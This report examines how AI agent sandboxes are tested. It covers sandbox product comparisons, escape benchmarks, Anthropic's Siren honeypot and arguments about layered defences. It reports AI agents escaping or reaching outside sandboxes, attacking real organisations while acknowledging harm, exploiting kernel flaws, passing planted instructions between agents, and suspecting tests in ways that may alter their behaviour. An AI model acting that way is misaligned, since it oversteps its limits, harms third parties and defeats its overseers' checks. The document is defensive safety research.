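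UK AISI later investigated Mythos 5's behaviour in simulated versions of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, correctly but for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. More damagingly, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

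Although Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming the test environment, it attributed the July incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. UK AISI (2026) also investigated the model's part in its incident, while insisting that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By that standard, all four organisations were responsible for what their agents could reach, but correcting their settings would not have changed what the models were willing to do.

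## How are the security claims for each level tested?

OpenAI first described the environment behind the July attack as highly isolated. That description is hard to confirm or refute because it doesn't specify what the environment protected, against whom, or with which settings. UK AISI's statement that no agent had escaped its virtual machine was true and much easier to check, but it covered only the host boundary.

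A claim that someone can check specifies four things:

- the adversary, including its skill, its starting access and how long it can keep trying
- the assets, such as the host's files, outside networks or the test's records
- the configuration, down to software versions and settings
- the period for which the claim should hold

For example, an evaluator might claim that an agent with administrator rights in a gVisor sandbox, no network connection and a budget of 100 million tokens cannot read the host's files. One such agent reading a host file would disprove the claim. The claim would cover one version of gVisor with its default settings, and it would expire when a stronger model became available or someone published a relevant flaw.

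Most tests depend on several claims like this. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) describes how to combine them into a safety case, a structured argument that a risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. The template concerns models' hacking abilities, but the method also suits a sandbox. A safety case for OpenAI's test would have needed a claim about the package service, and looking for evidence to support that claim might have exposed the shared login.

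### A comparison of five products

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of sandboxes for AI-written code. It assumes that hostile code is running in a sandbox on the operator's own machine, and it treats the host's kernel as the main asset to protect. The results are for each product's default settings as of May 2026. The comparison does not cover attacks between customers who share a machine, hidden channels through shared hardware, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, or attempts to exploit unpublished flaws.

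The study separates the engine, which does the isolating, from the product built around it. Some results come from probes inside running sandboxes on a single Linux server, and others from source code and public records.

| Product (engine) | Type | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Engine flaws published in two years | Engine version in the product | Public fuzzing of the engine |
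|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2, of which 1 escape | Unchanged for 471 days | Tests exist, but the project only compiles them |
| e2b, self-hosted (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2, both escapes | Unchanged for 399 days | None |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months | None |
| gVisor | Kernel in user space | 5 | 2 | 3, no escapes | Current | Continuous, with public results |
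| daytona (runc) | Container | 11 | 10 | 4, all escapes | Current | Two narrow tests |

"Escape" here includes flaws that could let an attacker cross the boundary, even if nobody has published a complete attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine the columns into a score, because operators care about different things, and they never count an inconclusive check as a pass. No product does well on everything, although gVisor comes closest.

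### Arguments from design

An argument from design identifies the components hostile code would have to defeat, as in the notes.txt example. Its great advantage is that it can apply to flaws nobody has found yet. About 3,500 Linux kernel flaws were publicly recorded in the two years to May 2026, compared with 11 for the five engines combined. The kernel flaws matter most for containers, because microVMs and gVisor keep hostile code away from most of the host's kernel.

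But this argument is about the engine, and a product may not use all the protections its engine supports. The runc engine works with all seven of the additional Linux protections that Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for. Daytona uses runc, but its own code starts each container with a setting that rules out four of them, and an unrelated omission rules out a fifth. Someone who knew only that Daytona used runc would therefore have overestimated its security. An operator who wants the five missing protections has to modify Daytona's source code.

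### The size of the exposed interface

The study picked 14 kernel features associated with past attacks and checked whether code in each sandbox could reach them. gVisor exposed 5 of them and arrakis exposed 12, partly because arrakis gives its guests access to the processor's virtualisation features by default.

A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable. The counts are also hard to compare between types, because a feature reached inside a microVM may belong only to the guest kernel. Arrakis's count of 12 is therefore not clearly worse than daytona's 11.

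A small interface can also contain serious flaws. Firecracker's filter permits 55 system calls to the host, the shortest list the study measured, yet both of Firecracker's recent flaws could let an attacker affect the host. Both were in the part of the interface that the filter leaves open. Measuring an interface shows how much code an attacker can reach, but not how good that code is.

### Published flaws

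Past flaws are some evidence of the quality of the code, and their type may be more informative than their number. Of the 16 flaws published for runc, 13 allowed escapes, and the recent ones repeat a kind of mistake that runc's developers had fixed before. gVisor's three recent flaws leaked information or affected only the inside of the sandbox.

The number of published flaws is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many people looked for them. libkrun had none. That could mean it has no flaws, its developers fixed some without announcing them, or few people have searched. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the last explanation is the most likely, because they found no public fuzzing or academic study of libkrun. Its project page also has only about 2,100 stars, a rough sign of interest among programmers, while Firecracker has 34,200 and only slightly more code. They therefore leave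 libkrun out of their ranking by published flaws. A long list of flaws can be equally misleading, since a popular engine that researchers actively study will accumulate reports even if its code is better than average.

A system's past security record is also a poor predictor of how long a claim about it will stay true. The study's original method listed Firecracker as having no published escape flaws, but two appeared in 2026.

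A sandbox engine's security record also omits flaws in the software around the engine. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed two such flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed. Before users had said they trusted a project, one flaw could allow the project's code to run and the other could leak data, including Anthropic API keys. Neither would appear in the engine's record.

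### Speed of patching

For most engines in the comparison, the time from announcing a flaw to releasing a fix was zero days. The developers keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready and then publish both together, so this figure doesn't measure how long the repair took. gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public, so users who kept up to date were already protected when the flaws were announced.

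Users get a fix only when the product they run adopts it, and the products differed greatly in how up to date they were. Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while the engine's developers issued 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona had the weakest boundary in the study, but its default installation included every recent fix to runc. The researchers couldn't determine from public information which version e2b's cloud service used, so a customer would have to rely on what the company says.

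These results cover a single month, and any of the products may have changed since. An evaluator would need to check the version again before each important test. In July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over a host, so even a developer with a large security team can be running software with known flaws.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge amounts of malformed or unexpected input and watching for crashes and other faults. It can find mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. If it runs for years and stops finding faults, that is good evidence that few easy-to-find flaws remain in the code it tests.

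Fuzz tests must be run to find flaws, however. Cloud Hypervisor has fuzz tests for 18 of its components, but the project's automated checks only confirm that the tests compile. An outside auditor, working by hand, eventually found a serious escape flaw in one of those components. Cloud Hypervisor would have passed a checklist that only required fuzz tests to exist.

gVisor is the only engine of the five with continuous fuzzing and public results. None of the three microVM engines has both, so an operator has to choose between the strongest type of boundary and the best public evidence of fault-finding. Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker privately, but outsiders can't see how well.

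Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced five flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because the flaws that a fuzzer catches early may never be made public. But fuzzing is much better at finding crashes than bad decisions, so it would probably not have revealed the gap in Cowork's allowlist, for example.

### Configuration checks

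A configuration check verifies that a particular sandbox has the settings its design assumes. These checks are easy enough to run before every test. Irregular's hacking exercises should have been offline but had an open internet connection. Trying to contact an outside site from inside the sandbox might have exposed the connection before any model found it.

The study's 28 checks for leaked host details are of this kind. The earlier SandboxEval suite has 51 checks for environments that run AI-written code. They cover problems such as data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

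This sort of check can find only the mistakes its author anticipated. It can also confirm that a safeguard is present without showing that it works. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a project that collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists, depending on the type of bypass, failed to block what they were meant to block.

### Expert attack exercises

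Skilled attackers can combine small weaknesses in ways that a checklist won't cover. In 2026, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin introduced a category for coding agents, whose targets included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Contestants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of the product, for instance by having the agent open a web page or project that the contestant controlled. The rules excluded attacks that worked only in the products' unsafe modes and attacks that merely persuaded the model to say something.

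Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three products, and one flaw in Codex earned $40,000. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws already reported to the developer. This could mean that few easy flaws remained, or that everyone was looking in the same places.

A successful attack disproves the security claim for the version attacked, but a failed one shows only that the contestants did not succeed in the time they had. The contestants were also outsiders attacking through the agent, so their results don't directly show whether an agent with administrator rights could break out. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's Siren, which tests agents for sandbox escape, addresses that threat more directly.

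### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program follows a written specification for every possible input. It is the only evidence here that can rule out a whole class of faults in the code it covers. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel that researchers proved correct in 2009.

The proof of seL4 covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Firecracker has about 85,000, and a sandbox in use also depends on a processor, firmware, a host kernel and configuration files. A proof has to make assumptions about whatever it doesn't cover. The June comparison didn't measure how much of any engine has been proved correct.

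The specification can be wrong as well. Even if engineers had proved that Cowork's proxy passed traffic only to approved domains, the theft through Anthropic's API would still have worked. Rashidi found the same weakness in all the enforcement systems he reviewed, which depend on people writing the correct rules.

### Asking an agent to escape

A more direct test is to put a capable agent in a sandbox and tell it to get out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called SandboxEscapeBench. Each of its 18 tasks places the agent in a container with a known weakness, inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses. The agent succeeds if it reads a secret text stored in the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine and hasn't reached the computer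 running the test.

Capable models can find and exploit known weaknesses in containers, and Claude Mythos Preview has now saturated the public set of tasks.

The benchmark's adversary is stronger in some respects than an agent doing ordinary work, because its task is to escape its container and nobody is monitoring it. However, the test is not demanding enough of the sandbox, because it includes only documented flaws, while OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown ones. Comparisons between older and newer models need care because the newer ones had 40 times as many tokens to work with.

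A fair test of this kind is hard to build. During the test's development, models reached the secret in four ways that the designers hadn't intended, including one that relied on default login details still being in place. Marchand and colleagues fixed these mistakes, then checked the records of successful runs for others. According to UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which is useful now that scores on the public set no longer separate the best models.

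According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the benchmark covered only container engines, and no equivalent test had evaluated agents against gVisor or microVMs. Direct public evidence was therefore scarcer for the stronger isolation levels than for the weakest one.

Edera, which sells software that runs each group of containers in a separate virtual machine, has tried to extend the benchmark to its own product. Its *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 of the 18 attacks outright and that no attack escapes a properly configured installation. Edera attributes one of the remaining two to an operator's mistake in sharing a folder and describes the other as a type of kernel attack that it had mitigated.

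This is weak evidence because Edera had an interest in the result and decided what counted as proper configuration. The tasks were also designed for containers, so a product with a different boundary may pass many of them automatically. For much the same reason, Andronchik and Lokhmakov decided not to replay old attacks. A fair test of a virtual machine would cover weaknesses in hypervisors and emulated devices, which SandboxEscapeBench leaves out.

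### What an agent can learn without escaping

UK AISI's OpenClaw experiment, in which an agent investigated its own deployment, tested a different claim: that a sandbox hides its surroundings. The agent's discoveries in UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* fall into five categories:

| Category | What the agent worked out | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
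| Organisation | UK AISI was running the sandbox | Names in network settings and certificates |
| Operator | An employee's full name | A username in the container's settings |
| Cloud provider | The provider and the specific hardware | Hardware and system identifiers |
| Internal architecture | How the institute routes and authenticates calls to models | The agent's own configuration files |
| Research activity | An accurate chronology of research themes | A service that listed more than 1,000 fine-tuned models |

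The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. One fix, a proxy meant to hide the institute's internal addresses, failed because the sandbox could still connect to outside services directly.

Most of this information came from UK AISI's own settings and services rather than from the isolation engine. A microVM that leaked nothing in the June study could still contain an employee's username if somebody put it there. The 28 checks and the OpenClaw experiment support different claims, and an operator that wants to keep its identity secret needs both kinds of test. The experiment used one agent on one platform, so it shows that agents can make such discoveries but not how often they do.

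The agent also concluded that it was being evaluated. This matters for every test that relies on an agent's effort, including sandbox tests, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. Removing more detail may not help, since UK AISI points out that an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

### No attempts in 122 runs

UK AISI saw no attempted breakout from its virtual machines in the 122 runs that led to its July incident. An attempt may still be possible, and a standard calculation gives an upper limit on its probability.

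Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of an attempt, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no attempts in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. For 122 runs, the bound is 3/122, or about 2.5%.

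The true rate could be far lower, but the runs alone can't show that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an attempt.

Even 2.5% may be too optimistic. An average over seven models can hide differences between them. Mythos 5 had only 43 of the runs, so the bound for that model alone is about 7%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left online. And the calculation assumes that the institute would have noticed any attempt.

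The result applies only to similar conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that statistical predictions from an evaluation hold for tasks drawn from the same set. UK AISI's agents had open internet access, so they had little reason to attack the virtual machine. At OpenAI, where the network was restricted, two agents took over the virtual machine that held their sandbox. A prediction for OpenAI's setup based on the 2.5% figure could have been badly wrong.

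Most importantly, the calculation measures only how often agents try to break out, not how well the virtual machine contains them. Measuring containment would require counting failed attempts, and here there were none. If 122 capable agents had each made a serious effort to break out and failed, the same formula would have given a 2.5% bound on their success rate. That would have been evidence of the virtual machine's strength, though only against agents of that ability with the same amount of time.

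### Few results are comparable

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, on the security of the environments in which agents run. He found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. An evaluator choosing between isolation levels can therefore rarely look up how each performed on the same test.

Of the five papers on isolation designs, one reports that its system adds less than 30% to the running time of most queries. Another measures how quickly its system can return a sandbox to an earlier state, and a third reports that its system intercepted every high-risk command in the paper's own evaluation. Even if correct, these results don't help anyone decide which design is hardest to escape.

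Researchers who build defences also tend not to use the results of those who break them. No isolation paper in the review retested its design under the conditions in which ShellSieve defeated many command lists. Another group measured how often agents take harmless actions nobody requested, and found rates of up to 17.1%. None of the papers on access control addressed that behaviour, although limiting an agent's permissions is an obvious way to reduce it.

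Rashidi assigned only one of the 39 papers to network egress control and one to keeping auditable records, which is odd given the network and monitoring failures of 2026. He gave each paper a single category, so others may cover these subjects in passing. Still, researchers seem to have paid much more attention to breaking out of sandboxes than to the routes agents used in most of the incidents.

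### Who does the checking?

Developers know their own systems best and can test them at any time, but they also have an interest in passing. One way to reduce this conflict of interest is an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a team could use its access to internal information to check more deeply and continuously than most outside arrangements allow. At OpenAI, a team like this could have asked in early July whether the people restarting the cyber tests knew what the responders had learned in June. An internal audit team would still be part of the company, though, and outsiders might never see its findings.

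Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as having their own agreements with OpenAI. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

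This kind of access is particularly useful for testing claims about containment. An evaluator with black-box access cannot learn which version of a hypervisor the developer runs or whether two workloads share a login. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research centre GovAI, similarly argues that embedded assessors can examine in more depth the risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. They could compare the written configuration with the real one, and attend a shutdown rehearsal rather than read a report of it.

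The arrangement also has weaknesses. The companies choose the assessors and agree the scope, and the same few organisations do much of the work. METR, for example, works with both companies and is discussing a review of UK AISI. If METR overlooks some kind of failure, there may be nobody else able to notice it.

Common standards would help, because assessors could check every developer against the same claims. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) sets out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements.

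*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A developer that disliked a finding could stop cooperating. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, took up the problem in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says current regulation lacks, among other things, statutory powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and enforceable containment. For now, a British developer or evaluator that calls its sandbox secure can largely decide who, if anyone, tests that claim.

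## Is sandboxing enough for a capable agent?

A sandbox can pass every available test and still fail against a stronger model a few months later. Security specialists disagree about how much this matters. Some think ordinary security practice, properly applied, would have prevented the damage of 2026 and will keep working. Others expect agents to find unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic assumes that any boundary can fail and wants monitoring and model training to back it up.

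### The case for established practice

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, says the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. He called the breach of Hugging Face more a story about containment than about an attacker. He drew the same lessons when Anthropic disclosed its own incidents a week later.

Thomas Ptacek, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), thought a freely downloadable model from 2025, with a suitable hacking harness, could have escaped in the same way and broken into most networks. He thought the episode was surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes".

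Anthropic's July incidents fit this view. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasted them with OpenAI's because Claude had not needed an unknown flaw to get online. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude reached real organisations. The account Willison quotes says Claude got into their systems through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that required no login. Ordinary precautions by either the testers or the organisations would probably have prevented the harm.

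Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. In runs that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. The search is the best evidence that sound boundaries hold, but it relied on automated monitors, which can miss escapes, and perhaps few of the models were trying to get out.

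A weakness of this position is that its defenders can blame almost any failure on someone not applying security practices properly. Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that OpenAI rebuilt its compromised package server in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. A careful administrator would have fixed it, but if one of the richest AI companies missed it during an incident, developers should plan for security as people actually practice it.

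### The case that agents will outpace ordinary boundaries

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, wrote that this approach "won't work", endorsing a blog post from the security company Trail of Bits about a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber. The post's author had suspected that the model would escape a virtual machine, and wrote that the frequency and manner of its success "removed all doubt". According to the post, an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to attack, and even a harmless feature such as a display adds more.

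The argument gets stronger when a developer runs many agents. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way through a boundary. Over 1,200 independent runs, about the number of agents that METR's investigators counted at OpenAI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or roughly 70%. If agents can pass on what they find, as they did at OpenAI, one success may let all of them through.

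Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws. Anthropic expects models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to become suitable for wider release as defenders harden critical systems. But finding a flaw first helps only if the fix reaches the sandbox in time. One product in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison had gone 471 days without an engine update.

Schneier's post gives no success rate, time budget or configuration for GPT 5.6-Cyber, so developers can't use it to estimate how long a particular virtual machine would last. The post criticizes "off-the-shelf" virtualization, and its complaint about exposed code applies less to microVMs, which leave out displays and most other devices. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still conclude that boundaries are useful, but that developers need smaller ones, air gaps or designs like Airlock.

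### The case for combining defences

Anthropic divides its defences between the environment an agent runs in, the model itself, and the outside content the agent can read. It argues that these defences should overlap because each has gaps. Training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do without limiting what it can do. A network rule does set a limit, but Cowork's rule could not distinguish a legitimate upload from a theft when both went to an approved address.

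The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, makes the related point that sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, but somebody still has to decide what the agent may do with it. In CoSAI's example, an agent's permissions covered which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the agent was supposed to reach that service.

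Model-based checks can also fail against a deliberate attacker. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode refused the command, which shows that one defence can block another. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, monitoring them, and keeping credentials away from them. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe option if an attacker might target the agent.

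How much the layers add depends on whether they fail together. Suppose an agent tries to escape in 2% of runs, the boundary fails in 1% of those attempts, and a monitor misses 17% of the escapes. If the boundary and the monitor fail independently, an unnoticed escape happens in 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.17 of runs, or about 1 in 29,000. If agents that can defeat the boundary can always fool the monitor too, the rate rises to 1 in 5,000. The 1% is invented for the example, but dependence between layers is a concern because UK AISI found in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

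In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers monitoring and sandboxing together with evidence about its models' behaviour. It concludes that these measures are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cyber incidents.

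### Green's argument about connected agents

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who tries to avoid working on AI, describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His account of the incidents partly supports both of the simpler views. OpenAI's agents got online through a chain of unknown flaws in the only service they were allowed to contact, but OpenAI also mishandled the warnings.

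He then makes an argument that would apply even if no boundary ever broke. It has four premises:

- Agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI left instructions for one another in a shared package store.
- Those instructions changed what the agents that read them did.
- OpenAI's alignment researchers have evidence that models will pass on planted instructions that copy themselves, although Green knew of no case outside research.
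- Personal agents belonging to different people can exchange text through email, chat and shared documents.

Green concludes that these are the ingredients of a worm, which is malicious code or text that spreads by copying itself from one victim to the next. Isolating each agent is therefore not enough if they still read what other agents write.

An agent's hacking skill matters little to the spread of this kind of worm. The agent only has to follow the planted text and send it on, which requires no flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. More capable models might even slow the worm down, if they are better at recognising planted instructions.

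Access and time matter much more. A worm keeps spreading if each affected agent passes it on to more than one other agent on average. If an agent's messages reach *n* other agents, and each follows the worm's instructions with probability *p*, the condition is *np* > 1. About 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark. At that rate, each affected agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. If an attacker found wording that worked 10% of the time, each would have to reach only 11. The worm can also spread over a long period, because text in a shared document can keep reaching new agents for months.

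The conclusion is stronger for personal assistants than for agents in development. A developer can remove a shared package store or give every run its own copy, but an email assistant has to read email to be useful.

### Siren: will an agent leave a weak sandbox?

Many of these arguments depend on how often agents try to get past a boundary while doing ordinary work. O'Rahilly and Kaviani, two Anthropic researchers, built Siren to measure this. It gives a model a routine software task in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, which include containers, gVisor and virtual machines. Something just outside the sandbox, such as a password, a file or an imitation of the internet, would make the task easier.

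The instructions never permit the model to leave the sandbox, but they may give it a reason to, such as a deadline or a request to search thoroughly. Everything runs inside a second, hardened sandbox, so a model that escapes the first cannot reach real systems. Different combinations of conditions produce more than 1,700 scenarios. Anthropic tested six models on the same scenarios, without the safeguards that accompany its products.

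Press coverage has mixed up three measures. *Reaching outside* means that the model accessed, or tried to access, something beyond the sandbox. *Use* means that it used what it found there. *Misaligned use* means use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports figures for reaching outside and misaligned use. His figures for use come from a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios.

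| Claude models | Reached outside (Siren) | Used outside material (separate evaluation) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 21–32% | 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% |

The newer models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but they seldom misuse what they find. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a Wired article in which the newest models "fell for the honeypot" between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time. This could easily be misread to mean that the models almost never left the sandbox.

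Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better. O'Rahilly told Wired that the company had added training examples of respecting limits, which "could be a driving factor". If those examples resemble Siren's scenarios, the scores may overstate how much the models have improved in other situations.

### Why a good score doesn't make a sandbox strong

Siren's sandboxes have holes by design. A model that never used one would get a perfect score, but the holes would remain open to a different model, or to an attacker who had taken control of the agent. UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench instead measures whether an agent can break out when told to, so a model could score well on it and still rarely try to escape in Siren.

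The percentages also don't predict how often agents escape in normal use, because real sandboxes have fewer holes and real tasks seldom give agents such a strong incentive to exploit them. But agents in normal use also perform far more than 1,700 tasks. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argued in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* that testing can show that a system fails but can never certify in advance that a model won't attempt something.

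Test results are even harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic had published about Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from the company's automated behavioural audits, investigators who looked at the model's internal workings judged that it privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

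A low misuse rate in testing is much less reassuring if the model nearly always suspects a test. Suppose a model misuses outside material in 1.6% of test scenarios, suspects a test in 43% of them, and behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one. Its misuse rate in the remaining scenarios must then be 1.6% ÷ 0.57, or about 2.8%. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, that rate would be 1.6% ÷ 0.10, or 16%. The 43% figure comes from other tests, so it may not apply to Siren.

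Siren could instead exaggerate the problem. O'Rahilly told Wired that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. But when researchers investigating Anthropic's July incidents edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models pursued no aim beyond their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop the task.

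### Does it help to tell the model the rules?

The easiest measure Anthropic tested was a short addition to the model's instructions. It named the type of sandbox and gave six rules, one of which was to stop and say so if the task needed something the model didn't have. This made the models 68–96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the rate for the four newest models fell to about 2% or lower, a cut of at least 90%, so the smallest improvements must have been in the older models.

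The wording of the task seems to explain much of why agents reached outside the sandbox. Faisal reports that deleting passages that gave the agent wide powers over its computer, or that asked for a thorough search and an account of it, lowered the rate by 23–26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure lowered it by at most 6 points. An agent that takes "search thoroughly" too literally is easier to correct than one that knowingly breaks a rule.

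Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox, which lowered the rate at which they reached outside it by 7–33 percentage points. Without such a tool, an agent that finds a fault may see little choice but to use it or give up on the task. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

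These results seem to conflict with a principle UK AISI adopted after its July incident, that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld, "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls." Yet UK AISI also listed missing instructions among the causes of its incident. Until then, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

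The two ideas are compatible as long as the argument that the boundary will hold doesn't depend on the rules. Rules reduce the number of attempts to reach outside the boundary, which prevents some accidents. They also make the remaining attempts more informative, because a reviewer has more reason to treat an attempt as serious if it follows a clear instruction to stop. But even at a rate of 2%, the chance of at least one attempt over 100 equally tempting and independent tasks would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the boundary must still withstand an attempt.

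Faisal goes further and claims that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support this claim because it never compared the rules with a properly built sandbox. According to 杨, Anthropic itself stresses that the measures don't replace configuring and patching the sandbox.

The rules given to a model also have to be accurate. In Anthropic's July incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly described it as having no internet access. Because a wrong description can be worse than none, a developer who describes a sandbox to a model should check the description before each run.
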